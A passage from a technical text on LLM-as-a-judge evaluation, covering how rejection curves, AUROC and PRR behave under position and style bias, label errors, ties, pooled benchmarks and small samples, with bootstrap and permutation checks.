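If right and wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the confidence scale, removing the verdicts in any part of it leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. Li and colleagues found an example when they asked three judges whether 200 chatbot responses contained false claims, without giving them any reference material. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of the responses, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its average confidence was 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.498. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did no better. They were even more confident on average, and their AUROCs were 0.482 and 0.510, so no confidence threshold would have made any of the three judges reliable.

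Accuracy by confidence band shows whether the curve is flat more directly than AUROC, which can be near 0.5 even when the curve is not flat, if errors cluster at both ends of the confidence scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives this accuracy for 1,548 ratings of English learners' essays on a five-level scale. JEV's rating matched the human one 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy was between 13% and 14% in each of the three confidence bands that held more than one rating. It was 13.2% on the most confident half of the ratings and 14.5% on the most confident quarter.

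A rejection curve can be flat whatever the judge's overall accuracy. The study also tested Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, on the same essays. Decider was right far more often, on 47.1% of the ratings, but its confidence was no more help in finding errors, with error rates of 53% and 52% in its two main confidence bands.

The evidence is less clear for the four small open models that compared search results in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. Qwen-3-8B had the largest gap in average confidence between right and wrong verdicts (0.974 versus 0.946), and Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest (0.982 versus 0.981). The study concludes that confidence is not a useful signal of reliability.

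Average confidence cannot fully support that conclusion. Most confidence values are close to 1, so confidence could still rank the verdicts usefully even if the averages differ only slightly. The average was also higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and dataset. However, these averages exclude every pair on which the model changed its preference when the passages were swapped, and the model was very confident in many of those verdicts.

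### Reversed curves

If the curve falls throughout as the least confident judgments are removed first, the judge is wrong more often when it is more confident. Li and colleagues found this pattern in Laya, a small open-weight model that returns probabilities through an interface like JEV's. They tested its English version on RM-Bench, which presents the same answers in several writing styles, some short and plain and others detailed, with or without formatting.

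| Which answer is more elaborate? | Laya's accuracy | AUROC | Right among verdicts with confidence ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worse one | 34.2% | 0.354 | 26 of 267 (10%) |
| Neither | 47.1% | 0.487 | 99 of 225 (44%) |
| The better one | 61.7% | 0.612 | 166 of 200 (83%) |

As the evaluator keeps only the most confident verdicts, retained accuracy falls from 34% to 10% in the top row and rises from 62% to 83% in the bottom row. This is probably because Laya responds to style more than to content, so its confidence is high when one answer looks much more impressive than the other. The curve then rises or falls depending on whether the more impressive-looking answer is the better one.

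Reversing the score would therefore not fix Laya. It would make the falling curve rise, but also ruin the curve for the pairs in the bottom row. An evaluator with new, unlabelled comparisons cannot tell which group a pair belongs to, and so cannot reverse the score only for the pairs that need it.

A weak reversal is harder to interpret. When judges checked 400 summaries against their source documents, GPT-4.1 mini made 124 errors and had an AUROC of 0.453. The standard error is about 0.03 if the judgements are independent, so the true AUROC could well be 0.5. JEV and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy as GPT-4.1 mini on this task, about 69% to 70%, but AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.722.

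### A late collapse

A curve can also rise at first and fall later. Suppose we swap the outcomes of two verdicts in the ten-comparison example from earlier sections, so that the one with a confidence of 0.99 is wrong and the one at 0.85 is right. The judge still has seven right verdicts and three wrong ones.

| Verdicts removed | Original curve | Curve after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
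| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The curves are identical until the evaluator has removed half of the verdicts, because both swapped verdicts are in the more confident half. The new curve then falls to zero, because the last six removals all take away right verdicts and the error at 0.99 makes up a growing share of what remains. The fall begins at a confidence of 0.70, far below the error that causes it, so an evaluator should look for the cause among verdicts with higher confidence than the point where the fall starts.

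The new curve has an AUROC of 13/21, or 0.62, which suggests that confidence still helps somewhat, but its PRR is about −0.16, which is worse than random removal.

The AUROC and the area under the rejection curve disagree because the area gives extra weight to high-confidence errors. Moving the error from 0.85 to 0.99 places it above four more right verdicts, which lowers the AUROC from 17/21 to 13/21. The move also keeps the error in the retained set for the last four points on the curve, where it lowers accuracy by 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. These losses reduce the average height of the curve from 0.87 to 0.66, just below the 0.70 expected from random removal.

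At rejection rates from 10% to 60%, the new curve is above 0.70, so rejecting by confidence score works better than rejecting at random. At 70% and above, it works worse. If the evaluator ignores rejection rates above 75%, as some studies do, the PRR changes from −0.16 to 0.31. Some methods for choosing a threshold also assume that errors become rarer as the threshold rises, and a sharp drop in accuracy at high rejection rates violates that assumption.

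Removing the most confident judgments first gives an early sign of the problem. The first step now removes the error made with 0.99 confidence, so accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78. In the original example, the same step lowered accuracy to 0.67.

### When the score itself is at fault

Accuracy can fall at high rejection rates because the model is confidently wrong, or because the formula that turns its output into an uncertainty score ranks some doubtful predictions among the most certain. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, found signs of the second cause in classifiers for items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. With one measure of epistemic uncertainty, accuracy dropped at high rejection rates on three of six datasets.

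The measure depends on how much the plausible probabilities for a prediction differ from one another. With two classes, a model with no information might treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Another model might have strong but conflicting evidence that the probability is either about 0.09 or about 0.91. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.19 to the first model and 0.39 to the second, so it rates the model with no information as more certain.

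Damke and Hüllermeier hypothesize that such cases caused the drop. Two other uncertainty measures gave rising curves for the same predictions, which supports their hypothesis.

A panel of LLM judges can have a similar problem. If three judges each give answer A a probability of 0.5, they agree perfectly. A score based only on the spread of their probabilities would rank that comparison among the most certain, even though every judge rates the two answers as equally likely to be better.

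### Errors that depend on answer order

Many confident errors come from the judge. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can give one verdict with high confidence, then the opposite verdict with equal confidence when the answers are swapped. If one answer is better, one of those verdicts is a confident error.

The small models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* often behaved this way. Depending on the model and dataset, they contradicted themselves on 24% to 45% of pairs when the passages swapped places. On about three-quarters of those pairs, their confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

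Larger judges vary. Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,850 pairs and counted how many of the changed verdicts had a confidence of at least 0.9 in the original order.

| Judge | Confident verdicts among those that changed | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 3 of 95 | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 23 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 77 | 0.817 | 0.905 |
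| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 of 152 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 131 of 187 | 0.692 | 0.833 |

Averaging the two orders greatly improves the ranking for the last three judges. It doesn't improve the ranking for JEV and GPT-6, whose changed verdicts already had low confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts than JEV but was confident in about half of them, so the number of changes alone is a poor predictor of the effect on the curve.

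More capable judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, but few are unaffected by it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead them. Reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and still changed 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7.

### Persuasive style

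RM-Bench directly tests for a preference for polished writing, which swapping the answers does not expose. Each of the 500 prompts in the sample that Li and colleagues used has a better and a worse answer, each written in three styles. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better answer is more elaborate in three of them (easy pairs), the styles match in three, and the worse answer is more elaborate in three (hard pairs).

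JEV's confidence was less reliable on the hard pairs, even after averaging both orders. When its confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 14 of 909 easy pairs (1.5%), 25 of 839 pairs with matching styles (3.0%) and 57 of 720 hard pairs (7.9%). Its AUROC fell from 0.870 on the easy pairs to 0.764 on the hard ones. Each group uses the same prompts, so differences in subject cannot explain the change, although rewriting an answer can slightly alter its meaning.

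JEV's curve kept rising despite these confident errors because its error rate fell as confidence increased. On the hard pairs, JEV was wrong on 17% of verdicts with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, 12% of those between 0.95 and 0.99, and 1.4% of those at 0.99 or above. But an evaluator would have to reject about three-quarters of the hard pairs to keep only the last group. A judge can therefore have a rising curve and still have a serious weakness at the threshold an evaluator would normally choose.

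GPT-6 was less sensitive to style than JEV. With one order at a time, GPT-6's error rate at high confidence was 3.9% on easy pairs and 4.9% on hard ones, while JEV's rose from 1.8% to 10.0%. Because JEV had the lower error rate on easy pairs, a benchmark where good answers also tend to be elaborate could make its confidence look better than GPT-6's.

Length alone can also affect a judge. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and measured bias towards longer text, which was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, shortening a passage without changing its meaning consistently lowered its relevance rating.

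### Missing knowledge

A judge often has low confidence when it cannot work out the answer, so rejecting its low-confidence judgments can remove errors. JEV does poorly on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. On logic puzzles, it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6. But its average confidence on JudgeBench was only 0.80, and most of its errors there had confidence below 0.9.

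Sometimes the judge is highly confident in a wrong choice on a difficult problem. One JudgeBench problem asks how far a parachutist has fallen on reaching 95% of terminal speed. One response chooses the correct answer, 345 metres, after a flawed derivation, while the other arrives at 270 metres. JEV preferred the second response with a confidence of 0.91, and GPT-6 preferred the first with a confidence of 0.94. JEV may have responded to the faults in the derivation instead of the final answer, but its accuracy hardly changed when Li and colleagues told it to prioritise the final answer on every JudgeBench pair.

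A judge's confidence may drop less when it lacks facts than when the reasoning is difficult. For example, JEV was close to guessing on the 200 responses without reference material, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.689 on the summaries with source documents, where it could look up each claim. The two tasks also used different texts and labels, so the source documents may not account for the whole difference.

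A judge can also lack information about the raters' standards. In all 12 of its most confident errors on the learners' essays, JEV gave the lowest level on some aspect of the essay's language, one or two levels below the human label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that the raters had learned in training what to expect of such students, while JEV had only the written description of each level. An essay with errors in almost every sentence matches a description of "errors throughout" but may still be typical work for a learner.

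Confidence then measures how clearly the text fits the description the judge received, and it can be high even when the raters used another standard. JEV's ratings were lower than the human ones on all five criteria where its AUROC was below 0.45. But they were also much lower for vocabulary in the essays, where its AUROC was 0.62. Decider came close to the raters' overall standard using the same descriptions, so missing instructions cannot be the full explanation.

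### Errors that judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took 12 of JEV's most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the same items, which gave 252 verdicts. The seven datasets include the three described earlier, on which other models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

Of these, 242 repeated JEV's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that about 127 would have done so without a special link to JEV's errors, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. Combining the three judges hardly helped, since the median of their ratings matched JEV's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items.

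More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors, and the original three judges repeated 97.2% when asked to reason for longer. Decider had the same problem. On its most confident errors, the original three judges repeated its answer in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

Disagreement among the human raters could explain some of this. On datasets with several raters per item, 62 of the 72 errors were on items where the raters had disagreed, so JEV and the other models may have given a reasonable minority answer. But disagreement cannot explain the results on HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions, because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there. The LLM judges still repeated JEV's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

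Asking the same judge several times provides even less independent evidence. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in repeated runs of one judge. A correlation of 0 means the runs make errors independently, and 1 means they are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

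Their model of the votes shows what this does to a rejection curve. In the model, the chance that a run is right varies between comparisons according to a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and s = 1/ρ − 1. The example here uses an accuracy of 0.617, the figure for Qwen3-4B, and five runs per comparison.

| Correlation between runs | Comparisons with a unanimous vote | Unanimous votes that are wrong |
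|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 38% |

If the runs were independent, a unanimous vote would be strong evidence that the verdict is right. But with a correlation of 0.95 between runs, rejecting every comparison with a split vote raises accuracy only from 61.7% to about 62.3%. The remaining errors all come from unanimous votes, so the evaluator cannot use agreement to rank them below the correct verdicts.

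Using different models reduces the correlation but may not remove it. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Finding the cause of an unexpected fall

An evaluator who sees accuracy fall under least-confident-first removal can begin with checks that need no new judgements.

1. Look at the first few verdicts that the program removes. They should be the ones with the lowest confidence. If they are not, the sign or the choice of score is wrong.
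2. Count the verdicts behind the fall. On one set of conversations, JEV's accuracy was 57.8% on its most confident half and 55.2% on its most confident quarter. The quarter held only 58 ratings, so one or two more right answers would have removed the difference, and chance is a sufficient explanation.
3. Calculate accuracy in separate bands of confidence, and look for errors above the point where the fall begins.
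4. Read those errors alongside their labels, since some of the labels may be wrong.
5. Redraw the curve with another score for the same verdicts. If the fall disappears, the first score was probably at fault.
6. Compare the judge's choices with the length and style of the answers. On JudgeBench pairs with answers of different lengths, JEV chose the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was better in 50%. A preference for length therefore could not explain its errors there.

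If the cause is still unclear, the next checks require running the judge again. Swapping the order of the answers and averaging the probabilities will expose errors that depend on position. Rewriting both answers in the same style tests whether presentation misled the judge. Supplying a source document, a worked solution or the raters' full instructions shows whether the judge lacked information.

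Another LLM judge is most useful when it disagrees, because the disagreement identifies a verdict worth checking. If it agrees, the evaluator still needs a person with the relevant knowledge to check the verdict or, for code and mathematics, a program that can test the answer.

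## How labels, mixed data and small samples distort the curve

A rejection curve can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well confidence ranks a judge's errors. Some reference labels are wrong, many test sets combine easy and hard material, and the right-hand end of the curve is computed from few verdicts.

### Random label errors

Suppose a share e of the reference labels are wrong, and that the chance of a wrong label does not depend on the judge's verdict or confidence. With two possible answers, a verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the judge's true accuracy is a, then

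observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1, a perfect judge appears 90% accurate, while a judge that guesses still scores 50%. A curve that truly rises from 80% to 95% appears to rise from 74% to 86%. The oracle curve still reaches 100% because the oracle ranks verdicts using the same faulty labels, so label errors also widen the gap between the judge and the oracle.

Random label errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the observed value as AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e, which holds when right and wrong verdicts are equally common. A derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, covers the general case. Let u be the share of verdicts marked right that really are right,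 and v the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

observed AUROC = ½ + (AUROC − ½)(u + v − 1)

The difference is large for an accurate judge. If the judge is right 90% of the time and e is 0.1, half of the verdicts marked wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.90 then appears as about 0.70, where the simpler formula would give 0.82. But the noise shrinks the distance between each score's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, so on a large set the better of two scores still has the higher AUROC.

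An evaluator who knows e can recover the true accuracy as (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies a more general version to judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. It uses one error rate for correct answers and another for incorrect answers, both estimated from a sample that people have checked. The correction increases the sampling error, by a factor of 1.25 when e = 0.1, and it fails if e changes along the curve.

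### Label errors that depend on the item

Label errors are seldom random, because a comparison that is hard for the judge is often hard for the person labeling it. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time at every level of confidence, so its true curve is flat. If 20% of the labels are wrong in the less confident half and 2% in the more confident half, observed accuracy is 74% in the less confident half and 88.4% in the other. Rejecting the less confident half then raises the curve from 81.2% to 88.4%, although confidence is unrelated to the judge's errors. If the two label error rates are swapped, the curve falls from 81.2% to 74%.

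An evaluator can check for this by drawing a random sample of comparisons from each confidence band and having someone relabel them without seeing the original label, the verdict or the confidence. If the label error rate is similar in every band, the simple correction is reasonable. If it differs, the evaluator should correct each band separately or fix the labels.

### The HaluEval adjudication

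Li and colleagues carried out a blinded review of this kind, though not on a random sample. Part of it drew on 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark that labels each answer as supported by the supplied evidence or hallucinated. A member of the research team reviewed the 36 answers on which JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, along with six controls on which both judges agreed with it. The reviewer saw neither the labels nor the judges' outputs. An LLM then did a second review, and a co-author settled the three cases where it differed from the first reviewer.

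| Judge | Errors, original labels | Errors, corrected labels | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 30 | 10 | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 4 | 86.7% | 98.3% |

Most of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 answers, and the review found the judges right on 24 of them. In 23 of those 24 cases, the answer had been labeled hallucinated even though the evidence supported it. JEV was slightly ahead of the other judge before the labels were corrected and behind it afterward.

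The corrected figures may still count some wrong judgments as correct, because the review checked only six controls from the answers on which both judges matched the label. It confirmed all six labels, but six is a small sample. The corrected set also has too few errors for a reliable AUROC, because each of GPT-6's four errors accounts for a quarter of its right–wrong pairs. The review did not cover the other 2,760 HaluEval answers in the study, so it is unclear how many of the confident errors there would still count as errors after the same review.

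The HaluEval error rate does not apply to other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the same review left JEV's accuracy at 78.6% and raised GPT-6's only from 93.1% to 93.7%.

### Ties and divided raters

With preference labels, a judge's verdict can differ from the label even when nobody has made a mistake. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a single rater will choose B 40% of the time, and the majority of five raters will choose B 32% of the time. If 90% prefer A, those figures are 10% and 1%. Using five raters instead of one therefore removes most of the noise from clear comparisons but little from divided ones.

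A judge may also be less confident on comparisons where raters disagree. If so, the curve rises partly because the remaining labels are more stable. That rise is real and useful for predicting whether a rater will agree with the judge, but it overstates how well the confidence score identifies the judge's mistakes. Drawing a separate curve for comparisons on which the raters were unanimous, or nearly so, helps to distinguish error detection from the effect of more stable labels.

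*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when human raters disagree, scoring LLM judges against their pooled ratings often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people. The study therefore reports each judge's agreement with the pooled label alongside the raters' agreement with each other and a matched human baseline.

The treatment of ties can change agreement rates as much as the choice of judge. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems, notes that the 81% agreement between Zheng and colleagues' human experts falls to about 63% when ties count as a verdict. In its own tests, pairs of LLM judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties included and 82% to 91% without them.

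Ties can also create a rising curve. Suppose a set has 1,000 comparisons, of which 200 are ties that earn half credit, and the judge is right on 85% of the other 800. Overall accuracy is 78%. If the judge has its lowest confidence on the ties, rejecting them raises accuracy to 85%, even if its confidence doesn't help identify errors among the other 800. In that case, leaving out the ties from the start would give a flat curve at 85%. An evaluator should state how ties are handled and, if there are many, draw the curve with and without them.

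Near-ties have a similar effect, and no rule for handling ties removes them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a pairwise judge was right on 66.3% of pairs with a small difference in quality and 94.1% of pairs with a large one. The same judge will therefore have a higher curve on a benchmark of clearly unequal answers.

### Biases shared by the labels and the score

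Label errors are especially misleading when their cause also affects the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues studied this in question answering, where researchers often use an automatic measure to decide whether an answer is right. One such measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Its common F1 version penalises extra words, so it can mark a correct but wordy answer as wrong. A standard uncertainty score, based on the probability of the whole answer, also rises with length, because each additional word lowers that probability. The uncertainty score therefore appears to detect an error when both it and the ROUGE-L score reflect the answer's length.

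In an invented example, half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and 80% of each are right. The measure marks 30% of the correct long answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes. Observed accuracy is then 80% on short answers and 56% on long ones. Rejecting the long answers raises observed accuracy from 68% to 80%, and a score that records only length has an AUROC of 0.64. With correct labels, the curve would be flat and the AUROC would be 0.50.

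Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness measures, on four models and four datasets. Answer length, counted in words or characters, was competitive with real uncertainty methods when the correctness measure relied on word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when an LLM judge decided which answers were right. Four people checked each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges matched their verdicts better than the other measures did.

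Researchers can also favour an uncertainty method through their choice of correctness measure. When Ielanskyi and colleagues replaced an average over several LLM judges with the most flattering measure for each method, the share of tests in which perplexity, a score based on average token probability, ranked in the top three rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. For answer length, it rose from 31% to 56%.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to measure correctness, after checking them against human labels. That advice is harder to follow when the system under test is also an LLM judge. If a second model supplies the reference labels and has the same bias toward polished writing as the judge, their shared errors, many of them high-confidence, count as correct verdicts and make the curve look better than it should. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same problem when one model both labels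 the answers and contributes to the uncertainty score.

Using several labelling models reduces the distortion caused by one model's quirks. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single LLM as the labeller, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Averaging the results from four labellers roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further gain. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the labellers share, so a sample of human or program-checked labels is still necessary.

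A link between length and error can also be real. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for answers based on supplied documents. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty methods in that setting. Within the fifths, however, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, so length helped identify the riskier groups but was little help in finding the wrong answers within a group. To run the same check on a pairwise judge, an evaluator can use the difference in length between the two answers as a baseline score, then redraw the judge's curve within groups of pairs that have similar length differences.

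### Benchmarks pooled into one curve

The same thing happens when an evaluator pools several benchmarks. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of one benchmark and 65% of another of equal size, and its confidence doesn't help identify its errors within either. Each benchmark's own curve is flat. But if the judge is always more confident on the first benchmark, the pooled curve rises steeply, because the evaluator rejects all of the second benchmark before any of the first.

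| Rejection rate | Pooled curve | First benchmark alone | Second benchmark alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| 25% | 85% | 95% | 65% |
| 40% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| 75% | 95% | 95% | 65% |

The pooled AUROC is 0.73 and the PRR is 0.58, almost the same as for the perfectly calibrated judge with evenly spread confidence described earlier. These measures cannot distinguish a judge whose confidence reflects how doubtful each verdict is from one whose confidence reflects only how hard the benchmark is. The AUROC is high because 57% of the right–wrong pairs take one verdict from each benchmark, and the right verdict has the higher confidence in 91% of those. If confidence were always higher on the harder benchmark, the pooled curve would fall from 80% to 65%.

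Such a curve is still useful if the judge will evaluate the same mixture and nobody has marked which comparisons are hard. Rejecting the less confident half sends the hard comparisons to reviewers and leaves verdicts that are 95% accurate. If the evaluator already knows each comparison's benchmark or subject, confidence adds nothing, because rejecting on that basis gives the same curve.

The pooled curve misleads when the mix of benchmarks changes. If all the new comparisons resemble the second benchmark, a threshold taken from the pooled curve rejects every one of them. Lowering the threshold to accept half of them leaves accuracy at 65%. Li and colleagues' results show a milder shift with a real judge. At a threshold of 0.9, JEV passed about 65% of JudgeBench pairs and 25% of RewardBench pairs to GPT-6. In an early version of the study, JudgeBench made up 53% of the held-out pairs, and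 JEV passed on 46% of all pairs. After the researchers added more RewardBench pairs, JudgeBench made up 17%, and JEV passed on 31.5% with the same threshold.

Other studies have found that pooling raises AUROCs or changes their order. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one score's AUROC for detecting deceptive answers rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the pool also included conditions in which the prompt asked for false content. According to the study, the pooled figure partly measures which prompt produced the response. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives pooled results for four sets of questions but does not use them as its main figures, because pooling can reverse the order of two methods. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

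*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) measures how often such reversals can occur by comparing all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from one language model across four tasks. In 66 pairs, one score had the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. The search covered all possible mixtures, including unrealistic ones, so 66 does not measure how often a typical benchmark would mislead.

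All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues put the scores on the same scale in every task, roughly by replacing each score with its percentile within the task. In the two-benchmark example, this would make the pooled curve flat at 80%. It would also discard the information that one benchmark is harder, so the adjusted curve would measure only how well the scores identify errors within each benchmark.

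An evaluator should therefore draw a separate curve for each benchmark and treat the pooled curve as a forecast only for that mix of benchmarks. It is also useful to compare the pooled curve with one that scores each item by the judge's average accuracy on its benchmark. If the judge's pooled curve is no higher, its confidence has not been shown to do more than identify which benchmark an item came from.

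### Few verdicts at the right-hand end

Florian and colleagues remarked in 2000 that the right side of a rejection curve varies more because it is based on less data. If n independent verdicts remain and their true accuracy is a, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). Suppose an evaluator keeps the 50 most confident of 1,000 verdicts, and 45 of them are right. Using 0.9 for a, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 79% to 96%.

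The standard error formula breaks down when a sample has no errors, because it gives zero. An exact upper bound can instead be calculated from the chance of seeing no errors. If the true error rate is p, that chance is (1 − p)^50 for 50 verdicts, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. So 50 verdicts with no errors are compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%.

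| Verdicts kept | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Upper bound on the error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.0% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 5.8% |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 13.9% |

Ba and colleagues illustrate the problem with five random splits of each benchmark. They measured the error rate among the half of the verdicts that their risk score rated safer. Its standard deviation across splits was 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena, where each test set had 3,465 items, and 4.2 points on LLMEval², where each had 40. On LLMEval², the error rate averaged 16% with their score and 17% with the best baseline. Half of 40 is only 20 verdicts, so that difference amounts to a fifth of one error per split.

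A long, smooth rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points share almost all their verdicts and so tend to be too high or too low together. The intervals above apply only to a point chosen in advance, so an evaluator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best needs a stricter method.

### Resampling by prompt

The bootstrap estimates how much the whole curve might change with a different sample of prompts. It works as follows.

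1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every comparison that belongs to each chosen prompt.
3. Sort these comparisons by confidence and recompute the curve and its summary measures.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. At each rejection rate, the middle 95% of the accuracies form an approximate confidence interval.

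Drawing whole prompts in the bootstrap matters because judgements on the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. Li and colleagues' RM-Bench sample has 9,000 judgements per judge but only 500 prompts, each judged 18 times. If the correlation between judgements on one prompt were 0.3, the variance of the average accuracy would be 1 + 17 × 0.3, or 6.1, times as large as for independent judgements. The average would be about as precise as one from 1,500 independent judgements. Li and colleagues draw 2,000 bootstrap samples by source question, which keeps all versions of a pair together.

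Intervals from small datasets can be very wide. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, reports an AUROC of 0.762 for one method on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with an interval from 0.741 to 0.782. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, the same method has an AUROC of 0.867, with an interval from 0.726 to 0.970. The second interval contains the first, so these results don't show that the method works better on programming.

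The bootstrap measures only the variation due to the choice of test items. It repeats any wrong labels and keeps roughly the same mixture of benchmarks, so a narrow interval does not rule out the distortions described above. It also fails when the most confident verdicts contain no errors, because resampling them cannot produce one, and the exact bound is better in that case.

### Testing against a random order

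A permutation test checks whether an uninformative score could easily have produced the observed curve. The evaluator keeps the right and wrong marks fixed, shuffles the confidence values among the verdicts, recomputes the AUROC or the area, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled results at least as good as the real one.

For the ten-comparison example used throughout, the p-value can be calculated exactly without simulation. The three errors can occupy the ten positions in 120 ways, and 11 of these give an AUROC at least as high as the observed 17/21, so the p-value is 11/120, or about 0.09. With a set this small, random confidence could plausibly produce even a curve that rises from 70% to 100%.

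The choice of shuffle should depend on the question. In the two-benchmark example, shuffling confidence across the whole pool would give a tiny p-value on a large set, because confidence separates the benchmarks. Shuffling only within each benchmark preserves that separation, so the result would no longer be statistically significant. With either shuffle, a low p-value shows only that the ranking is better than random. On a very large set, an AUROC of 0.52 could be significant and still be of little use.

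### Comparing two scores on the same verdicts

Comparing two confidence scores by their separate intervals can miss a clear difference between them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) finds that its leading method's interval overlaps that of at least one competitor on every dataset, including one with only 30 queries. This overlap is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the methods perform equally well.

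A paired comparison of two scores is more sensitive. In each bootstrap sample, the evaluator computes both scores' AUROCs on the same verdicts and records the difference. Agnimo and colleagues do this with 1,000 resamples and report the interval containing the middle 95% of the differences. If that interval excludes zero, it is evidence that one score has a higher AUROC than the other.

Pairing helps because an unusually easy or hard sample affects both scores in a similar way. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and the correlation between them across samples is 0.8. The standard error of their difference is then

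√(0.03² + 0.03² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.03) ≈ 0.019

Without the correlation, the standard error of the difference would be 0.042. A difference of 0.05 is 2.6 standard errors with the correlation but only 1.2 without it, although the two scores' separate intervals look the same in both cases. The method requires both scores to rank the same verdicts, which one-order and two-order scores do not do by default.

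## Choosing a confidence threshold from the curve

To accept verdicts automatically, an evaluator has to pick one point on the rejection curve and use its confidence value as a threshold. Accepted verdicts on new comparisons will often fall short of a target, such as 90% accuracy, if the evaluator simply takes the lowest threshold at which the curve reaches it.

### Why the best-looking point is too optimistic

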